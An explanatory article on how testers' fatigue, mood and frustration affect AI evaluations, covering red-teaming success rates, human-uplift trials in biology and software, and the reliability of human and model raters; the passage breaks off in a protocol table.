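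The effects of practice and fatigue can cancel out. Suppose a rested beginner with a 5% chance of success per attempt makes 20 attempts at each goal, and so reaches about 64% of the goals. If practice later raises the chance per attempt to 7% but fatigue reduces the number of attempts, the tester may still reach about 64%.

| Stage | Chance per attempt | Attempts per goal | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
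| Rested beginner | 5% | 20 | 64% |
| Practised, slightly tired | 7% | 15 | 66% |
| Practised, very tired | 7% | 10 | 52% |

When testers are slightly tired, the success rate barely changes, even though practice and fatigue have both had an effect. When they are more tired, a model tested late would look safer by the share of goals reached but less safe by the success rate per attempt. Reporting the number of attempts alongside both rates would reveal this conflict.

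Kim and colleagues report that most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success, but this is weaker evidence that practice helps than it first appears. Every attempt before a first success is a failure by definition, so success rates would rise afterwards even if nobody learned anything. Someone with a constant 63% chance of success would have a rate of 0% before the first success and 63% on average afterwards. The participants' accounts are better evidence, since one said they "got the hang of it" as they went along. The researchers also saw the attacks become more sophisticated.

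Experience doesn't always help. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for weaknesses in predictable places and become less creative. Success rates can also rise over a long exercise because unsuccessful people drop out. Researchers could avoid mistaking this for improvement by following the same people throughout.

The effect of a model's behaviour on its attackers is harder to predict. Attackers may stop because a well-protected model frustrates them with refusals. They may also stop because a poorly protected model produces upsetting material, which would make that model look safer than it is. In both cases, the attackers' reaction would mediate the model's effect on the results. An irritated attacker might also write in a harsher tone and get different replies, as other emotional users can.

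A rest break could help separate the effects of fatigue from those of practice, because rest should reduce tiredness without erasing what people have learned. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the red-teamers a break in the middle of a long session, keep total working time the same, and compare the two groups' next attempts. If the rested group did better, fatigue would be a likely explanation, provided people hadn't spent the break thinking up new attacks.

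## How do effort and frustration affect human-uplift trials?

Unlike red-teaming, a human-uplift trial compares what people achieve with a model to what they achieve without it. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and treat the difference in results as the model's effect. That effect depends on effort, because people who stop reading the model's answers or stop turning up gain nothing more from it, however good it is.

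### Equal at the start

Random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same mix of cheerful, tired and impatient people on the first day, but their moods can diverge after that. One group spends hours using a model, which may leave them encouraged, bored or exasperated, while the other group works without it. Mood changes caused by using the model are mediators, so their consequences belong in the model's measured effect.

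Participants also know which group they are in. Drug trials can hide this with placebos, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People with the model may put in less effort and rely on it, or use it more than they normally would because they assume that is the point of the study. People without it may get discouraged, or try harder to prove they can manage.

Some of these reactions would also happen outside a trial. People who use a chatbot know they are using one, so the confidence it gives them is part of its ordinary effect. But people wouldn't be disappointed at missing out on the model if nobody had it, so a trial whose control group makes less effort out of disappointment will exaggerate what the model adds.

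### A 20-point gain that averages 12

Suppose a model raises the chance of completing a task by 20 points for the 60% of people who use it well. It does nothing for the other 40%, who give up on it after a few bad answers. The average gain is

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

The 12-point figure is the average gain to expect if people like the participants got access to the model. The 20-point figure is the gain for someone who uses it well, which matters more to a security agency worried about a few determined attackers. An employer considering a training course needs both figures. If training raised the share of people who use the model well to 90%, the average gain would rise to 18 points. Fatigue could lower it. If only 40% of a tired panel used the same model well, the average gain would be 8 points.

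Random assignment lets researchers measure the 12 points directly. The 20 points are harder to measure because nobody knows which members of the control group would have used the model well. Comparing the good users with the whole control group overstates the model's benefit. If the good users would succeed 40% of the time without the model and everyone else 10%, the control group averages 28%. With the model, the good users reach 60%, which is 32 points above the control group, although the model added only 20.

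Dividing the average gain by the share of good users gives the correct gain for them, 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points, but only if the model has no effect on everyone else. If it misled the other 40% and lowered their results by 5 points each, the average gain would be 10 points and the division would give about 17. Researchers also have to define good use without looking at who succeeded, or the definition guarantees a large gain.

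Comparing only the people who stay to the end can reverse a trial's result. In another invented trial, each group has 50 skilled people and 50 strugglers. All the skilled people stay, and 60% of them succeed. Strugglers who stay succeed 20% of the time, and anyone who leaves fails. The model helps only by getting more strugglers to stay, so the group using it has more successes overall but a lower success rate among those who stay.

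| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strugglers who stay | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total successes | 30 + 8 = 38 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| Success rate, everyone | 38% | 32% |
| Success rate, those who stayed | 42% | 53% |

The model helped six more people succeed, but it seems to do harm when only the people who stayed in the trial are counted. Those who stayed in the model group include many strugglers who would have left without the model, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

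### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a working biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Participants worked on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

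The researchers analysed all 153 participants and then, separately, the 128 who met the attendance standard, normally at least 35 sessions.

| Outcome | Who counts | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks | Everyone | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Three core tasks | Regular attenders | 6.3% | 7.8% | −1.6 (−11.5 to 8.2) |
| Growing cells | Everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
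| Growing cells | Regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) |

The trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome, but it couldn't rule one out. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

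The result for growing cells, one of the core tasks, is an example of dilution. The figures imply that only two of the 12 irregular attenders without AI succeeded, and two of the 13 with it. Because most irregular attenders failed in both groups, removing them widens the gap between the groups, much as removing the 40% did in the invented example.

Among regular attenders the gap is also statistically significant (p = 0.025), but this evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and did not correct for testing four separate tasks. The regular attenders in the two groups might also have been different kinds of people, even though 64 qualified in each. If five of the 64 in one group had failed instead of succeeding, its success rate would have fallen by 8 percentage points.

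Few people dropped out, perhaps because the researchers paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how long people would persist without pay.

### Similar frustration, falling confidence

Participants in the laboratory trial rated their effort and frustration every day for each task they worked on, using the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The table gives weekly averages.

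| Rating | With AI, week 1 | With AI, week 8 | Internet only, week 1 | Internet only, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Frustration fell in both groups. By the last week it was 0.4 lower in the AI group, but individual scores typically differed from the average by about 2, so chance could easily produce that gap. Hong and colleagues describe the groups as similar. The averages may also miss the worst frustration, because people who dropped out stopped rating it.

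These ratings test whether access to AI changes how people feel. The trial did not report whether frustrated participants were less likely to succeed. Frustration could have reduced success equally in both groups without affecting the difference between them.

Beliefs about AI changed more than frustration did. Between week 2 and week 8, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people in the control group, who didn't have AI, became more convinced that it would have helped. Even so, the control group wasn't measurably more frustrated than the group with AI.

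The researchers even collected some baseline data after the trial had started. They surveyed participants' perfectionism and confidence in their own abilities at the fifth session. Average confidence was almost identical in the two groups (3.9 out of 5 with AI and 3.8 without), but by then everyone had known their group for four sessions.

Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple rule that more use brings better results. That evidence is thin, because the estimated odds of success were 1.39 times higher for each typical step up in use, with a wide interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

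Incomplete messages are another possible reason for the small gains. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the OpenAI or Google models, the only ones for which the researchers could check uploads. A novice may not know how to describe an unhealthy-looking dish of cells, and a photograph could show the missing details. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed, and sometimes the problem was the model's advice. On one task, models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI requested the right ones no more often than those without it.

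AI did seem to help people make progress. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Participants could choose what to work on, so AI may have helped partly by making a daunting task easier to begin. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from this and how much came from better technical advice.

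### Frustration in written notes

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit on computer-based biology tasks and reported that AI made people more frustrated. Ten people without science degrees answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds usually did one long task each, either with or without AI. Access to AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not the increase in accuracy.

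Alternating the conditions helps control for fatigue. Each of the ten participants serves as their own comparison, and any weariness that builds up over two months affects both conditions about equally. But people who have recently used AI know what they are missing when they work without it. After tasks without AI, the researchers also asked participants which obstacles they suspected a model might have helped them overcome. If this made people try less hard on later tasks without AI, the study would overstate the benefit of AI.

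Participants could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. They were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to push through frustration. Early stopping probably explains only a small part of the gap, because scores without AI stayed largely flat over time, while scores with AI rose on most sets of tasks.

The evidence on frustration comes from participants' notes, which a language model labelled for emotions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised the share of notes expressing frustration by 38.6 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 65). However, while both groups had a question about feeling stuck, only the AI group had instructions to describe moments when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating".

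The estimate also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, 31% of participants expressed frustration at least once when they had AI, and 22% did when they didn't. The adjusted estimate for feeling overwhelmed is a rise of 39.5 points with AI, but the unadjusted share was lower with AI (10%) than without it (21%). Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the unadjusted shares because the two conditions may have involved different tasks, but an effect that changes direction after adjustment deserves little confidence. Participants also rated tasks as less difficult when they had AI. A model can make a task easier and still frustrate the person using it, but this study doesn't establish that this happened.

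Participants left good answers from the models unused. On a test of laboratory techniques, the best model working alone scored 49%, while people with AI scored 25%. Part of that gap comes from choosing the best model after seeing the scores, which participants couldn't do. Zhang and colleagues also report that deferring more to the models was associated with better results. On a very hard general exam, however, people with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had identified some of that exam's questions online, which may have helped.

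AI made no clear difference on one long task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone received the key research paper at the start, so there was less for the models to add.

### Advice that never reached the answer

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, participants also left good suggestions unused. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, they left it out of their final answer about half the time or more.

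A control group helps explain such a loss. People with models did worse than those without at identifying relevant conditions and no better at deciding what to do, according to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated). Boredom with an imaginary illness, shared by both groups, can't account for that difference. A fluent answer may have led some people to stop looking, while the control group kept searching in their usual way. Bean and colleagues didn't measure effort, so this is a guess.

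Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully than these participants did, because they feel them and care about the outcome, or less fully, because they are in pain or frightened. The trial can't show which would happen more often.

Experts have this problem too. The same summary describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases. Access to a model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

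### Easier work that took longer

Trials with software developers give the best evidence that perceived effort can differ from measured performance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each.

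Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

One possible explanation is that AI made the work easier and the developers mistook ease for speed. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using the AI code editor from the trial. Becker and colleagues class this trade of speed for ease as a factor with an unclear effect because they did not measure effort systematically. The result is still a reason not to rely on participants' impressions to judge how much a model helped.

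Incomplete messages were a problem even for these experts. Developers said the models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay, and one said this knowledge was very hard to pass on. Years of experience may therefore make a person's requests less complete, because much of what they know seems too obvious to mention.

Developers knew whether they could use AI on each task, which may have changed how they worked. Several said that being in the study sometimes led them to overuse AI. They could also choose the order of their tasks after the coin toss. If they saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy, AI would look slower than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out. A fixed or random order would have prevented it.

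Unfinished work probably didn't cause the slowdown. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI.

### Developers who refused to go without

When METR repeated the experiment, the prospect of working without AI discouraged some people from taking part. The new trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these data unreliable for measuring the true effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

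Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. He said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

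Developers who expect to be frustrated by doing a task without AI may withhold it from the trial. Randomisation can't correct this because it happens before tasks are assigned. The comparison remains fair for the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks no longer represent their work. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on three-quarters of a developer's work and 50% on the rest, for a total saving of 20%. If the developer withholds all the tasks with the 50% saving, a perfectly run trial will show a saving of 10%.

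Abandoning tasks after they are randomly assigned is a different problem, because it makes the comparison between working with and without AI unfair. Some developers in the new trial were less likely to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI will be easier, and AI will seem less useful than it is.

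METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though how much more is unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, puts the time saving at 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer, compared with about 6% overall. Its author chose values that favour large savings, to explore how much of the saving the estimates might leave out because of the missing tasks.

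METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to put up with tedious work, though METR thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more. Higher pay might keep reluctant people in a trial and persuade them to submit the tasks they dread.

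## How far do raters' fatigue and mood change the scores they give?

Raters score a reply after the model has written it, so their fatigue and mood can affect the score only through the marks they give. Researchers should be able to measure this effect easily by showing people the same reply on a good day and a bad day, recording how they feel, and comparing their marks, but they have rarely done all of this. Most of the evidence concerns disagreement between raters, which also has other causes.

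### Strict raters, bad days and different values

Suppose two raters disagree about whether a joke about religion makes a reply unsafe. One may be stricter about everything, one may be irritable today and would have let the joke pass yesterday, or they may disagree about what a chatbot should joke about. Averaging each person's marks over several days would reduce the effect of a bad mood but not the other two differences. A developer who treats a disagreement about values as noise may never learn which people the model offends.

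*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out three kinds of reliability, following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability means that the same person gives the same label later, reproducibility means that different people give the same label, and accuracy means that labels match a known standard. Fatigue and mood can harm all three, but stability most directly measures change within a person. Researchers usually test it by repeating items the rater has already seen. The repeats make the job longer, which can itself make raters careless.

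A rater's second label may also differ from the first because the rater has learned in between. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after the main task to measure this. By contrast, *Who and What?* (2026), which relates labels for offensive language to features of the text and the rater, does not account for each rater's own consistency or for the order of the items.

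Raters sometimes say that their mood affects their labels. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of labelling misogynistic tweets, one worker said that on some days they think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and choose "non-hate speech". This shows that mood can affect a rater's label, but not how often it does.

Lasting differences between raters may well affect scores more than fatigue or mood does. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of model replies on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed poorly about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) and better about similarity of form (0.61). But when the same rater saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order, the new score was never more than one point from the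 old one. This limits how much passing moods could have changed the scores but doesn't rule out an effect, since one point can matter on a five-point scale.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives a rare example of one rater's labels shifting between days. Two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. On 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them labelled the two batches on different days, and found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so gradual tiring is an unlikely cause. The rater may have been in a worse mood on the second day, but the researchers had also analysed the first batch by then, which could have changed what the rater noticed. Because the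 examples came in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Why 90% agreement can be poor, or too good

In an invented example, two raters judge 100 replies.

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 replies, but most of that agreement would happen by chance, because each of them calls 90% of replies safe. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa gives credit only for agreement beyond that:

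kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

If half the replies were unsafe and the raters still disagreed about ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software, two reviewers judged from 32 recordings whether the agent had edited the program before looking at the relevant behaviour, and they agreed on 31. Kappa was 0.94, close to the raw agreement of 97%, because chance agreement was only about 50%.

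Neither measure reliably detects fatigue. If one of the two raters gets tired and starts clicking "safe" every time, agreement on the unsafe replies drops sharply. If both do it, they agree on all 100 replies and miss every unsafe one.

### More replies or more raters?

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to study disagreement about safety in detail. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

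A safety expert and the majority of the raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. Fatigue is one possible reason, since rating the whole set takes almost 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation. But the experts also write the rating guidelines, and they may have a stricter idea of safety. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from errors and poor task design. The dataset includes the time of every response, so other researchers could check whether raters' scores changed as they went on.

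The scoring rule also means that careless clicks bias the results toward "unsafe". Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made it unsafe. Someone who clicked "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions would mark about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove this bias, because mistakes on a safe conversation can only make it count as unsafe.

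With a fixed budget, a developer can buy ratings of more replies or more ratings of each reply. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice using DICES and other datasets. They drew one imaginary model's labels from the human ratings, and made a second model worse by randomly changing 30% of its labels. Then they looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show which model was better.

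They did this twice, first treating the ratings of each item as unrelated to those of other items, and then accounting for the same people having rated many items. The table gives the cheapest combination that reached statistical significance.

| Data and measure | Ignoring repeated raters | Tracking repeated raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority verdict | 125 conversations × 40 ratings (p = 0.019) | 125 × 40 (p = 0.045) |
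| DICES, how opinion divides | 25 conversations × 40 ratings | 10 × 100 |
| Toxic comments, majority verdict | 500 comments × 1 rating | 2,500 × 1 |
| Toxic comments, how opinion divides | about 55 comments × 9 ratings | 50 × 20 |

Tracking the raters weakened the evidence or increased the number of ratings needed in every row of the table. The increases are approximate because the researchers tried only a few budgets (500, 1,000, 2,500 ratings and so on) and at most 100 ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues recommend more ratings per item, which suits a study of how raters' opinions differ. For finding the majority verdict on toxic comments, however, collecting one rating for each of many comments worked best.

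When the same people rate many items, their habits don't average out. If raters' pass rates typically differ from the average across raters by 10 percentage points because some are lenient and others strict, a five-person panel's average will typically be off by about 4.5 points, whether the panel grades 100 replies or 10,000. Pandita and colleagues tracked who gave each rating but not when, so their results cover lasting habits rather than fatigue.

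### Longer runs of the same label

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring fatigue. Three native Setswana-speaking students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets, in a training batch and then seven batches of about 500. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. The researchers interpret this as "autopilot" labelling by people who had stopped thinking about each tweet.

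Runs of that length also occur without any fatigue. If tweets come in random order, the average run is

1 ÷ (1 − the chance that two random labels match).

In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Two random labels would match about 38% of the time, so even an alert rater would produce runs of identical labels averaging 1.6 tweets. In a batch with 60% neutral tweets and 20% each positive and negative, the average would be 1.8. Each batch contained different tweets, so a change in the mix could produce much of the increase in run length. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the increase the mix doesn't explain.

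The previous item may also affect a rater's score. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three datasets that giving a label can make the same label more or less likely on the next item, and that a poor item can raise or lower the next score. This could lengthen runs of the same label even when the rater is rested.

The time between the three students' labels was the strongest predictor of their agreement on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 where more than a day separated the first and last label. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and a similar view of borderline cases. But students who labelled within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking, which is worth checking because near-perfect agreement is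 unusual on a subjective task. The gaps were also much longer in the late batches, some of which coincided with university deadlines, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from that of the batch.

Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that change came while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did use speed as a check. It plotted the time seven raters spent on each of 60 pairs of stories, and kept one very fast rater partly because that person's pace stayed steady. Removing this rater barely changed the result, which is more convincing than the steady pace.

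The Setswana study did not measure how tired the raters felt. It found that agreement was only weakly related to the length of a tweet and the certainty of its language. Neither measure captures irony, which the researchers consider a major source of doubt between "negative" and "neutral". Mixing some tweets from the first batch into the last would have shown whether the raters or the tweets had changed.

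Changes in a rater are easier to see on items with known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed so distinctly, so they are not typical.

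Mortágua's (2025) thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, assumes that mood and fatigue affect raters' accuracy and does not test whether they do. It describes a system that picks the best available person to label each item, based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. All the raters were simulated. Mortágua assumed that each point of mood on a ten-point scale changed accuracy by 6%, based on studies of productivity in other kinds of work. Mortágua found no figures for fatigue, so the simulation assumed a loss of 2% or 4% after 50 labels and again after every further 20.

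The system reportedly did 37% to 42% better on correct labels than one that used only past accuracy. This gain is unsurprising, because the program that chose the raters had access to the rules that governed their mistakes. The thesis shows that tracking mood and fatigue would help if they had these effects and an employer could measure them, but it provides no evidence about how large the effects are in real people.

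### Judges before lunch

Psychology offers reasons to expect both mood and fatigue to affect scores. According to mood-as-information theory, people judge a thing partly by how they feel at the time, and can mistake a feeling with another cause for a reaction to it. A rater who is annoyed about a late train might find a chatbot's reply annoying. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, also tends to decline over a long session. If 5% of replies are unsafe and a rater's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%, the measured rate of unsafe replies falls from 4.5% to 3.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

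The best-known field evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, with the rate returning to about 65% after a food break. They cautiously suggested mental depletion as the cause. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that the drop is implausibly large. It equals almost two standard deviations, while a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found that mental depletion had an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero.

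Critics offered two explanations for the decline in parole approvals that don't involve tired judges. One was the order of cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard learned from people involved in the hearings that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last within a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they adjusted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

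Glöckner's explanation depends on when judges take their breaks. Granting parole took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing it took 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave more of the likely approvals for the next session. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit when five minutes were left, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The simulated judge made no errors and never tired, but the approval rate still fell sharply towards the end of each session and recovered after the break. The original study had also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, which exaggerates this pattern.

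Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole boards with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, including those at the end of each session. The approval rate fell from about 60% to around 30%, a much smaller drop than in the original study. Officials told the researchers that the prison service set the order at random, and 11 recorded case characteristics were balanced across positions. The researchers also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planned breaks were the main cause. The case for some effect of order is now stronger, but the study doesn't show whether fatigue, hunger or mood produced it.

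Evidence on fatigue from other jobs is mixed. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports an effect on credit decisions at a bank where software set the order of cases, so staff couldn't leave the hard ones until last. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no effect in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Meier and colleagues also cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost and were less lenient on hot days. Those results fit the idea of mood as information, with a loss or hot weather as a proxy for the judge's mood.

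Raters of AI models could easily produce the same illusion. Suppose 90% of short replies and 50% of long ones deserve to pass. A rater whose replies are 80% short in the morning and 80% long in the afternoon will pass 82% before lunch and 58% after it, even if every verdict is correct. If model A writes short replies and model B long ones, an analyst who adjusts the scores for afternoon fatigue will remove part of a real difference between the models.

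The order of cases can also change verdicts directly. In the experiments reported in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, some rulings became more like the previous one and others less like it. The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a study in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. Anyone who changed the question order halfway through a project could mistake that seven-point difference for a change in the raters.

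### Votes for long and cheerful answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Since the same person judges both replies at the same time, a mood that makes them harsher towards everything has little effect on the choice. But a mood that changes what they like can affect it. For example, a tired visitor might skim and choose the reply that looks more thorough, or prefer the shorter one.

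The site does not measure visitors' moods, but it does estimate how much the style of a reply affects their votes. Its basic ranking assigns each model a strength, and the difference between two strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. In 2024 the site's operators added style to the same regression:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (weight × difference in style).

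The style features were the reply's length and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it had. For each feature, the difference between replies A and B is (A's amount − B's amount) ÷ (A's amount + B's amount), put on a common scale. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the features' weights together from all the votes. With a weight of 0.25 on length, for example, a reply one unit longer on that scale would win about 56% of votes against a reply from an equally strong model.

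Length had by far the largest weight. After adjusting for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the operators made the style-adjusted ranking the default. They also introduced an adjustment for sentiment, which counts emojis and uses a language model to label each reply's tone from very negative to very positive, but doesn't measure the voter's mood.

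The adjustment can remove too much. A longer reply may win because it contains a useful warning that the shorter one lacks, and the regression can't separate that from a preference for length. Because the length is part of the model's output, the unadjusted ranking may be the better guide for someone who will use the replies as they come. The adjusted ranking is more useful for estimating how models would compare if they wrote in a similar style. Neither ranking corrects for fatigue, because the regression's weights are averages over rested and tired voters. Testing whether tired people give more weight to length would require a record of how long each voter had been rating, or of how they felt.

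### Judges that never tire

Language models can grade thousands of replies without getting bored, and many developers use them in place of people. Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* warns against a similar argument in law, where writers cite the hungry judges study to support automated decisions. If the human weakness is doubtful or smaller than people think, it is a poor reason to accept a machine's biases.

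Model judges often favour longer replies, replies in a particular position, or text from their own family of models. They can also be too generous, as GPT-5.1 was with the customer-service agent. Rewording their instructions can change their verdicts.

A consistent bias can distort a comparison more than random variation in human ratings. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer replies and the judge picks the longer reply 60% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, the wordier model will have won about 60%, with a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points, even though the correct figure is 50%. Repeating the test with the same judge would give about the same wrong result. Human raters whose moods varied independently of the models would give noisier results centred on 50%, as long as they didn't also prefer longer replies.

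Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Showing each pair in both orders balances out a preference for the first reply, but not a preference for longer replies. To find other errors, developers can have people grade a random sample of each model's replies and compare their grades with the judge's. Developers need to check each model separately because the judge may make different mistakes on each. This requires human raters again, but the sample can be small enough to grade in short sessions, with a few hidden repeats to test whether the raters' standards have changed.

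## How should an evaluation control for the tester's state?

Testers' moods change during the week, but a team can organise their work so that good and bad moods affect every model about equally. It can also measure how much mood affects scores and adjust the final scores to reflect the users it cares about. The table lists eight steps in order. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the step and reported its effect on results, and "in use" means that they have adopted it without measuring its benefit. No published evaluation appears to combine all eight, so the protocol as a whole is a proposal.

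| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the target quantity | Recommended in published guidance |
| 2. Have each tester use every model, in balanced order | In use |
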